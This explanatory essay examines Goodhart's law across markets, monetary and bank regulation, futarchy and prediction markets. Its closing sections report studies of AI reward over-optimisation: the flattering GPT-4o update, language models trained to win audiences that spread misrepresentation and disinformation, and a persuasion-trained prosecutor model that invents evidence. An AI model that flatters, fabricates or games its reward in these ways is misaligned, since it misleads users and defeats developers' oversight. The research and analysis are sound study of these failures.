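Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a condition called compactness, pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push value below any given level, provided that a missing feature's lower bound is low enough. Compactness requires that, for any standard of value, the feasible states that meet the standard form a set that includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or bad.

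With a lower bound of zero on hidden quality, the cereal's value falls no further than 4.25. If hidden quality could fall to −10, perhaps because the maker had let the grain become contaminated, visible quality would end at 4.32 and the cereal's value at −5.68.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the cereal example satisfies it, yet customers who start with the worse cereal end up better off. It is too strong because it rules out any scale of value that has a worst possible score. If no state scores below zero, every feasible state meets a standard of zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded when lower bounds are ignored, which violates compactness. But the value of every cereal could be rescaled to between 0 and 1 without changing which cereals are better, and the maker would still neglect hidden quality.

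Neth proposes two other conditions.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest value, some missing feature is above its lower bound. If so, maximising the proxy can't produce the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every affordable state that reduces it to its lower bound is worse than the start. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were.

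The cereal meets Minimal Balance from both starting points, but it meets Actual Balance only from the better one. People can apply either condition without measuring value on a numerical scale, because they only need to agree on which states are best, or which are better than others.

Both conditions fail when the missing feature isn't worth its cost. For example, buyers lose nothing if a washing machine's maker leaves the inside of the casing unpainted. Actual Balance is most plausible where custom, law or makers' scruples already keep hidden quality high, so buyers in those markets have the most to lose if makers pursue profit harder. Where hidden quality is already very low, even a crude proxy may improve things.

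*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can also be disastrous when it includes every feature but trades them off wrongly. In their simpler example, a controller sets two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If the controller's ratings match on the first three but give the crash a 1, it chooses the crash. A thousand settings with 999 correct ratings would be no safer, because a thorough search would find the wrong one. A nearly accurate proxy can therefore lead to the worst outcome, though the example doesn't show that it usually will.

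### Crazes and bestsellers

In the railway example, the single error is in the worst possible place. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study measures that are the sum of the goal and an error, like a sales ranking that depends on both quality and luck. In most of their cases, the error is unrelated to the goal. When someone keeps only the options with the highest measure, the result depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error's distribution.

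If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the measure gradually becomes less useful for ranking the options that remain, but stricter selection still produces better ones, because very large errors are rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach the same conclusion when the error is related to the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error does. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the average goal is about:

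m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. The average goal keeps rising with *m*, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this form of Goodhart's law benign.

When a proxy's errors have heavy tails, selecting more strictly on it can make results worse. Imagine 10,000 cereals, half of them good and half poor. Sales follow quality exactly, except that ten cereals, chosen at random, outsell all the others because of crazes so large that quality hardly affects their sales. A shop that stocks the 5,000 bestsellers gets about 4,995 good cereals. A shop that stocks only the top ten gets about five good ones, no better than if it had picked ten at random.

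El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for goals with an upper limit and errors that follow a power law, a distribution in which enormous values are fairly common. As selection on the measure gets stricter, the average goal rises and then falls back to what a random choice would give. They offer a rough guide to when stricter selection starts to make things worse. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than the top half, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The guide isn't reliable in every case, though. In one of their cases, where the goal also follows a power law, stricter selection starts to do harm only at around the top one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works extremely well. Searching hard for profit is therefore safer in a market where a few products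 are enormously better than the rest.

If errors are unrelated to the goal, very strict selection wastes effort but, on average, leaves buyers no worse off than choosing at random. Selection does worse than that only if large errors favour bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. In the cereal example, suppose that an addictive additive causes the crazes, and only poor cereals contain it. Then all of the top ten are poor. So whether the thing that makes a product harmful also makes it sell may matter more than how closely sales track quality on average.

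Nobody knows how common such errors are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on the question. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any direction the proxy does not constrain. They do not prove this, and the argument applies less well to bread, since buyers check most of what matters about a loaf when they eat it.

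### An agent that shops for a household

The proxy in a market can also be somebody's estimate of what a buyer wants. Picture an agent who spends a household's budget at fixed prices. The household's utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts it gets, with weights that add up to 1. The best plan is then to spend a share of the budget on each good equal to its weight. But the agent has to guess the weights, and spends according to the guesses. With two goods, true weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ and guesses *g*₁ and *g*₂, the household loses:

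c₁ ln(c₁ ÷ g₁) + c₂ ln(c₂ ÷ g₂)

If the household cares equally about food and medicine, the right share for medicine is 50%. The table shows the loss from a wrong guess as an equivalent budget cut.

| Share spent on medicine | As bad as losing |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2% of the budget |
| 10% | 40% of the budget |
| 1% | 80% of the budget |

Small misjudgements of a good's value do little harm, but giving a good almost no weight is ruinous, even if every market price is accurate. The logarithmic utility function exaggerates this harm for most goods because it makes having none of a good infinitely bad, which is closer to the truth for medicine than for lipstick.

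In simulations of this model, the agent ranked 1,000 possible baskets by its guesses. When the guesses were typically wrong by a factor of about three, higher-ranked baskets were better on average, all the way to the top. When they were wrong by a factor of about twenty, quality rose with rank until roughly the top 50 baskets, where it dropped sharply. Errors that large often make one good seem far more important than the rest, so the highest-ranked baskets contain little else. An agent who knew how unreliable its guesses were could avoid this by spreading the money more evenly.

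### What the models leave out of a market

The hidden features in these models never become visible, but buyers in a real market can discover poor quality and go elsewhere. This protects them only if they learn faster than makers change their recipes.

A market also has many firms searching at once. Some of them can profit by serving the minority of shoppers who check hidden quality, which a machine optimising a single proxy would never do. But more searching also finds more rare opportunities, including bad ones. If one product idea in a thousand exploits some weakness in buyers, ten firms trying one idea each have about a 1% chance of finding one, while ten thousand firms are almost certain to.

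The limit on resources can also change. If better technology raised the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 100, a maker who cared only about visible quality would end up with a cereal worth 6.63, better than the original 6. Growth can make up for a lot of neglect, which may be the best defence of an imperfect proxy. But the best possible cereal would then be worth 11.29, so the loss from neglecting hidden quality would nearly double. A society could therefore keep getting richer while falling further behind what it could have had.

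Products can also change what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The service chose among 100,000 algorithms using a test that underestimated this drift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the algorithm with the highest test score scored 986 for true satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. The simulation shows that choosing the top scorer on a proxy can give a very bad result even when the proxy correlates well with the goal, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as strong evidence about real services.

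Finally, governments can set a minimum for hidden quality. A law requiring at least 3 units would give the cereal a value of 6.58, very close to the best possible. Inspectors would only need to know whether a cereal passed, not exactly how good it was. A minimum of 4 would be too strict, because it would leave the maker with only 2 units of visible quality and reduce the value to 6.

### Changing the proxy, using several, or stopping early

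Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. When the cereal has 4 units of visible quality and 2 of hidden quality, resources spent on hidden quality add about four times as much value as resources spent on visible quality, so the designer should reward hidden quality for a while. They prove that a designer can steadily improve outcomes this way if she updates the proxy often enough for the machine's speed and the machine doesn't waste resources. The machine must also not stop her from changing the proxy. That condition is hard to meet in a market, because firms often lobby against new rules.

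Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and a designer who knew all that would hardly need a proxy. A less ambitious version is still useful. A consumer magazine that starts testing cereals for pesticide only needs to know that makers have begun to neglect something, not what the ideal cereal is.

Using several measures makes each harder to exploit. If their errors are independent and about the same size, averaging four measures halves the typical error. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that one enormous error can still dominate an average. If four critics give a cereal 4, 5, 5 and 6 points and a fifth, whom the maker has bribed, gives it 1,000, the average is 204, but the median is still 5. An inspector can also choose at random which test to use, so that makers can't prepare for only one. None of these methods helps with a feature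 that every measure misses. Shoppers, critics and shop managers all judge a cereal within weeks, so they will all miss the same slow harm to health.

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising, or to search less hard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while one with the right limits on its abilities produces something valuable. Cross and colleagues favour designs that choose at random from the top options instead of taking the best one. In the example of the crazes, a shop that picked at random from the 5,000 bestsellers would choose a good cereal 99.9% of the time.

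Neth considers optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. This only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard. The effects may be delayed, or the change may have another cause. Children's health could decline because they exercise less, or improve even though their cereal is getting worse. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so anyone who relies on stopping early needs to leave a safety margin.

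In a competitive market, a firm that alone stops searching early may lose its customers to one that doesn't. A tax on profits wouldn't necessarily slow the search either, because the recipe that earns the most before a 30% tax still earns the most after it. The tax makes a difference only to owners who also care about something besides profit. If an owner would lose $10,000 of profit by sparing her customers a harmful ingredient, the tax reduces her loss to $7,000.

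## Does a market price stay informative once decisions are tied to it?

A government that distrusts its own judgement could promise to follow a market price. For example, a central bank might raise interest rates whenever traders expect too much inflation, or a regulator might step in whenever a bank's bonds become too cheap. Hayek's account of prices seems to support such rules, since prices reflect knowledge that officials lack. But a central bank affects inflation far more than any one of Hayek's tin users affected the price of tin, so traders who forecast inflation also have to forecast what the bank will do.

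### An inflation forecast that never moves

Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2%. Traders learn that inflation will be 5% unless the bank acts, but the bank doesn't know this. Each unit of tightening lowers inflation by one percentage point, and the bank follows a rule:

tightening = k × (forecast − 2)

Traders know the rule, so they forecast what inflation will be after the bank has responded:

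forecast = 5 − tightening = 2 + 3 ÷ (1 + k)

| Strength of reaction (k) | Forecast | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.3% | 2.7 |
| 99 | 2.03% | 2.97 |

The harder the bank reacts, the less the forecast moves. If the bank kept inflation at exactly 2%, the forecast would always be 2%, whether the economy needed three units of tightening or none. The bank couldn't tell these cases apart, so it couldn't keep inflation at 2%. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, prove a similar result in a much richer model. Strict targeting of private forecasts typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, which is an outcome where people's forecasts fit what everyone then does.

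A k of 99 would bring inflation to 2.03%, which may be close enough to the target, but it fails if the market quotes forecasts only to the nearest tenth of a point. At a quote of 2.0%, the bank does nothing and inflation is 5%. At 2.1%, it tightens by 9.9 units and prices fall by 4.9%, so neither quote can be right. Bernanke and Woodford also find that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly, and that under looser rules based on forecasts, several different outcomes can be equally consistent with what people expect.

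In Goodhart's examples from the 1970s, a statistical relationship broke down. Here the forecast can be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide, because it already takes the bank's response into account.

Bernanke and Woodford conclude that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy. With one, it can ask traders about something it doesn't control. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, points out that they would let a bank put private forecasts of economic shocks into its model. A forecast of the 3-point shock stays informative however strongly the bank reacts to it. Woolsey objects that they assume everyone knows the true model, when forecasters disagree. He wants the bank to adjust its own forecast somewhat towards private ones. The central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand were already targeting inflation forecasts they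 made themselves when Woodford wrote *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*.

In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (2004), Bernanke, by then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that trying to meet the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". He still used those expectations to check whether investors had understood the Fed. He also warned that prices reflect more than forecasts. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds is a common measure of expected inflation, but it includes a reward for risk that studies put at 0.35 to 1 percentage point.

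### Rescuing a bank when its bonds fall

Regulators have good reason to look at the prices of a bank's shares and bonds. Sarin, in *Dynamic Regulation*, notes that banks report their official capital only quarterly and that sophisticated firms can manipulate it. But Birchler and Facchinetti (2007), in *Self-Destroying Prophecies*, describe what could happen if a regulator promised to recapitalise any bank whose bonds yielded 5 percentage points more than government bonds. If recapitalisation always worked, a bank at that threshold would be safe, so nobody would sell its bonds that cheaply. The yield would never reach the threshold, and the regulator would never act. But without recapitalisation the bank might fail, so its bonds should be cheap.

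A partial rescue avoids this contradiction. If everyone knows that the regulator will halve a bank's risk of failure, bonds priced for a 3% risk imply a 6% risk without the rescue. This is like the inflation rule with a k of 1.

Many decisions are all or nothing, however. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows why that makes prices harder to interpret. Suppose a rescue adds $20 million to a bank's value, and the regulator wants to rescue only banks that would otherwise be worth less than $50 million. Investors will pay $60 million both for a bank worth $40 million that they expect the regulator to rescue and for a bank worth $60 million that needs no help. The regulator therefore can't tell from any price between $50 million and $70 million whether the bank needs rescuing.

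To tell such banks apart, the regulator needs its own estimate of a bank's value, which in this example must be accurate to within $10 million. Bond and colleagues reach this conclusion even though they assume traders know the bank's condition perfectly. Promising in advance to follow a rule based on the price doesn't solve the problem. A second market, in bets on whether the regulator will intervene, can help.

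Prices are more useful to the regulator if its action hurts investors. Suppose it closes each weak bank and sells the assets at a loss of $20 million. The market then values weak banks at less than $30 million and healthy ones at more than $50 million, so the regulator can tell them apart by price alone.

There is some evidence that investors anticipate rescues. Both papers cite a study of American banks, which found that the bonds of troubled banks rose in value after unexpectedly bad inspections. Birchler and Facchinetti propose a security that cancels out this effect. If a bank's risk of failure is 6% without help and 3% with it, a promise to pay $1 if the bank survives is worth 94 cents without help and 97 cents with it. If the payment falls to about 96.9 cents whenever the regulator intervenes, the security is worth 94 cents either way, and the regulator can infer the 6% risk from its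 price.

Relying on a price can also change how people trade. In Bond and Goldstein's *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (2011), speculators each know something about a firm and dislike risk. When a government uses its own information to help weak firms, it reduces the speculators' risk, so they bet more heavily on what they know and the price becomes more informative. If the government relies more on the price, speculators lose some of this protection. The government may therefore do better to commit to not using the price fully, and Bond and Goldstein suggest that an official who overrates his own information would have the same effect. The result reverses if the government closes weak firms instead of helping them.

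Investors may also change what they try to find out. *China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2020) shows in a model that when a government intervenes to steady the market, investors may study its next move instead of the companies. Taxing or subsidising trades may not fix this. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) finds that traders can gather too much or too little information, and that a policy based only on prices and trading volumes generally can't correct both their research and their trading.

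### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In 2003 an American defence agency planned a market for bets on events such as terrorist attacks, but dropped it after a moral outcry. Birchler and Facchinetti note that even the economists who discussed the plan did not ask whether a price could both predict an attack and help prevent it.

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on that project, has proposed markets that deal with this circularity by forecasting the result of each possible decision separately. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) describes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives oversee an official measure of national welfare that reflects what voters want. Speculators bet on what the measure will be under each possible decision, and their bets are used to judge which policies would raise it.

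Each proposed policy has two markets, which can use what Hanson's web page *Futarchy* calls "called-off bets". Bets in the first market count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the second count only if it doesn't. Traders whose bets don't count get their money back. If traders expect welfare of 65 with the policy and 60 without it, the government adopts it. Similarly, a central bank could see forecasts of 2% inflation if it tightened by three units and 5% if it did nothing.

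Unlike an ordinary market, futarchy has a stated goal, so people can say whether it has failed. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would keep democracy's way of combining values and change only how it combines information. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily.

The official measure would also be a proxy, and many traders would be searching for policies that raise it. If it left out loneliness, a policy that raised incomes by isolating people could be adopted. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson wants independent agencies to measure welfare, with enough monitoring to deter corruption, but honest officials can still measure an incomplete index.

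### A good policy that looks harmful

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that called-off bets show what traders would expect on learning that the government had adopted a policy, which may differ from the policy's effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection earlier, using an American election as its example.

Suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, and a stimulus would raise welfare by 5 points in either. Officials have private information about which is coming, and they usually adopt a stimulus in a slump.

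| | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare without the stimulus | 40 | 80 |
| Welfare with the stimulus | 45 | 85 |
| Chance that officials adopt it | 90% | 10% |

If officials adopt the stimulus, there is a 90% chance of a slump, so traders expect welfare of 49. If officials don't adopt it, traders expect 76. Anyone who took this difference to be the effect of the stimulus would reject a policy that always helps.

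One reply is to make the government follow the closing prices, so that officials can't act on private information. Dynomight argues that this isn't enough. Suppose policy A will produce welfare of 60, while policy B will produce either 100 or 0 with equal probability, and a report released before the market closes will show which. A trader who buys B early gets her money back if the report is bad, because the government then chooses A, so she can pay almost 100 for B even though its expected result is only 50. Once the report is out, the government still chooses the better policy, but anybody who relied on the early prices would badly overrate B.

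In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that making some decisions at random solves the problem. Suppose a lottery decides whether to adopt the stimulus in 1% of cases, and only bets on those cases count. The stimulus is then as likely to be adopted in a boom as in a slump, so the prices are 65 with it and 60 without it, which correctly show a gain of 5. But traders have much less reason to do research if only 1% of their bets count, unless the stakes are much larger. A company might accept random decisions about advertising, but a legislature could hardly use a lottery to decide whether to go to war.

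### LIBOR

People can also distort a price deliberately. A well-documented case is the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, which determined payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks stated the interest rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. LIBOR was the average of these rates after the highest and lowest quarters were dropped.

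Suppose 16 banks submit rates, so LIBOR is the average of the middle eight. One of those eight banks submits 3.50% when its honest estimate is 3.00%. Its figure is now too high to be counted, and another bank's 3.08% takes its place, which raises the average by 0.01 percentage points. A trader who receives LIBOR on $10 billion for three months gains $250,000.

Traders at several banks asked colleagues to adjust the figures in this way. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million, and several other banks later paid more.

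LIBOR was easier to distort than an ordinary price because banks could change it without trading. Its main American replacement, SOFR, is based on more than $1 trillion of actual overnight loans a day. Moving that rate would take very large trades, though doing so could still be worthwhile if enough money depended on the result.

### Prediction markets in 2025 and 2026

Hanson argues that people who try to manipulate a prediction market mostly lose money to better-informed traders. In a laboratory experiment he published with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, prices were no less accurate when some traders had a reason to push them up. But in a 2025 study, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that used play money, and could still detect effects on prices 60 days later, although these had partly faded. Markets with more traders and more trading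 were harder to move.

Trading volume can also be misleading. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of past trading on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, was probably wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves.

People can also change the event they are betting on. In October 2025, traders bet on which words people would say during an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out a list of those words. This did little harm, but a minister who could bet on her own decisions would have a reason to choose whatever paid best. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket user made over $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. If the user had inside information, the bet made the price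 more accurate, but the chance of such profits also gives insiders a financial stake in what happens.

A bet can be hard to settle even when everyone can see the event. In 2025 traders on Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit by July. He wore an outfit that many news organisations called a suit, but the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on the market's disputed cases, decided that it didn't count. A bet on a welfare index would leave far more room for dispute.

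Manipulation can be cheaper in a decision market than in an ordinary prediction market. Suppose a contractor wants the government to adopt a project. It sells bets on welfare without the project until their price falls below the price of bets on welfare with the project. If the government then adopts the project, the market cancels the bets on welfare without it and refunds both the contractor and the traders who bet against it, so those traders earn nothing for being right. They can profit only if they push the price back up before the decision.

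Some cryptocurrency projects already use markets in their own tokens to decide on proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to get a proposal approved without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that a secure version can't yet run without human reviewers, because some of the remedies depend on them.

### Where following a price works

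Prices are safest to follow when the decision hardly affects what traders are forecasting. Bond and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Richard Roll, which suggests that orange juice futures predict the weather better than America's National Weather Service. A grower who covers trees because of those prices doesn't change the weather. Similarly, Birchler and Facchinetti think a job candidate may be right to turn down a company whose share price has just collapsed, because investors weren't predicting that candidate's decision.

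Circularity can be useful when an authority wants to control a price rather than learn from it. If a central bank credibly promises to keep its currency within a certain range, traders may keep it there without the bank having to buy or sell anything.

A regulator can also use a price to decide what to investigate. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2001 that a large change in the yield on a bank's debt could prompt closer monitoring. Inspectors can then find out whether the bank is in trouble or investors are reacting to something else before anyone decides on a rescue.

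## What happens when AI systems are optimised for market success?

Companies that build AI systems use people's choices to make a huge number of small adjustments to a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or honest, so developers train it further on the answers people prefer. They can similarly train it on the sales pitches that win customers or the posts that win likes.

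### Two answers and a rater

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second system that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers raters pick.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

Reward models commonly turn choices into scores with this formula:

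chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If 73% of raters pick answer A, its score is 1 point higher than B's. If 95% pick it, the gap is about 3 points.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace the training method to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined "values". The 82% figure is less surprising given that they drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works on learning from human feedback.

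Ratings avoid one fault of prices, since a rich rater's choice counts no more than a poor one's. But raters pay nothing for an answer and usually don't bear its consequences. Someone may rate medical advice highly because it sounds confident, without having to follow it. Hausman's first condition for treating a choice as evidence is that the chooser has true beliefs about the options. Raters often fail this condition because they can't tell whether an answer is correct. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people a few minutes to check a model's answers. Training on human approval made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before.

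In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) object to the theory behind the method as well as to its errors. The theory, which they call "preferentist", holds that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people form them from values and can ask whether they ought to have them. Instead, they propose that the people an AI system affects negotiate the standards it should meet. An AI homework tutor, for example, might have to meet the standards of a good teacher, even if pupils give higher ratings to a tutor that hands over the answers.

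*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but considers negotiation too weak a remedy. It argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences can make a society work badly, and that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. It proposes a minimum standard that nobody can bargain away, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people have. Whoever wrote that standard would face the same difficulty as any official who claims to know better than the buyer.

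### The best of 150 answers

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, researchers at OpenAI, measured what happens when developers optimise too strongly for a reward model's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and searched for answers that the smaller ones scored highly. As the search intensified, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

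One way to search is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true improvement fitted a simple curve:

improvement = d × (α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and it grows slowly with *n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the improvement is greatest when *d* is 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when *d* is 4, which takes about 24 million answers.

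Later research has reduced this problem without solving it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that combining several reward models helps, but that the models share some errors, which the chatbot can still exploit. Developers now also reward chatbots for results a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. That works well for mathematics and programming, but a computer can't check whether a sales pitch was good for the buyer.

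### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no formal test for flattery, and it released the update because the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it.

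OpenAI therefore had both a measure and people's judgement, and followed the measure. It corrected the mistake quickly because many users could see that something was wrong, but subtler flattery might have lasted longer. Some customers may also want to be flattered. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that it soon restored the old one for paying subscribers.

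### What Twitter users clicked and what they wanted

Social media companies were training systems on people's behaviour long before chatbots became popular. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will like, reply to or share, and show those posts first. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for 806 users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. They also asked the users which posts they wanted to see.

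Anger appeared in 62% of the political posts the algorithm picked, compared with 52% of the most recent political posts. Hostility towards the other side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement was a fair proxy for what they wanted in general. It was a poor proxy for what they wanted in politics, because they liked the algorithm's political posts less than the ones they would have seen without it.

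Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, since people tend to want posts from their own side. Stated preferences weren't necessarily a better guide to what was good for users or for public debate.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

Twitter's algorithm could only choose among posts people had already written, whereas a language model can write whatever text wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models write when they compete for customers, voters or likes. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay about competitors who sacrifice what they value to win.

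El and Zou used two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote sales pitches for products, speeches for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the facts they were given. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model played these people based on short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

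The models were trained in two ways. The first taught a model to imitate the versions that most of the audience chose. The second also taught it to predict what each audience member would say about the two versions. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages of each kind for bad behaviour, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

| | Model | Before training | After the first method | After the second method |
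|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
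| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou summarise these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. They write that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures also come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

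The evidence for the largest effect is much stronger. After the second method, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and all three checks gave nearly the same result. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell by 28.9%.

"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any message that contained a number or statistic missing from the source, so it would count a true figure from elsewhere but not an invented quotation. One flagged post gave a death toll of 80 where the source had "at least 78". For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which can appear in messages that contain nothing false. People who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

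El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism increased again for both models and both methods, so chance is less likely to explain those results. But on average, disinformation in speeches did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation in posts fell in three of the four cases and rose by 77.4% in the fourth.

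They also tested whether real people found the trained model more persuasive. Thirty-eight people compared Llama's pitches for 49 products from before and after the second kind of training. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that a seller can use simulated customers to improve its pitches. It doesn't show that the winning pitches were the false ones, and nobody had to buy the product or find out later that a pitch was false.

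El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the change might come from any further training, whatever it rewards. To test this, they could have trained a third version on pitches picked at random.

### A prosecutor that invents evidence

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model prosecute real cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played a juror and, after each of three exchanges, gave the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for increasing that probability. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, so false claims were easy to identify.

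A model with 4 billion parameters moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after it. The model also went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. The trained models made up more claims even when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception among models that bargain for money.

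Honest methods worked too. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasive strategies across 8,800 trials and found that logical argument, misrepresentation and false information were all among those associated with larger changes in the juror's view. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn. Similarly, a cereal maker benefits from higher sales whether they come from a better recipe or a cartoon mascot.

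The models didn't always seem able to identify their own claims as false. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether claims they had invented were true, trained models made more mistakes than untrained ones, and they did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. Yet a model that learned to identify invented claims almost perfectly still used about as many dishonest strategies as before.

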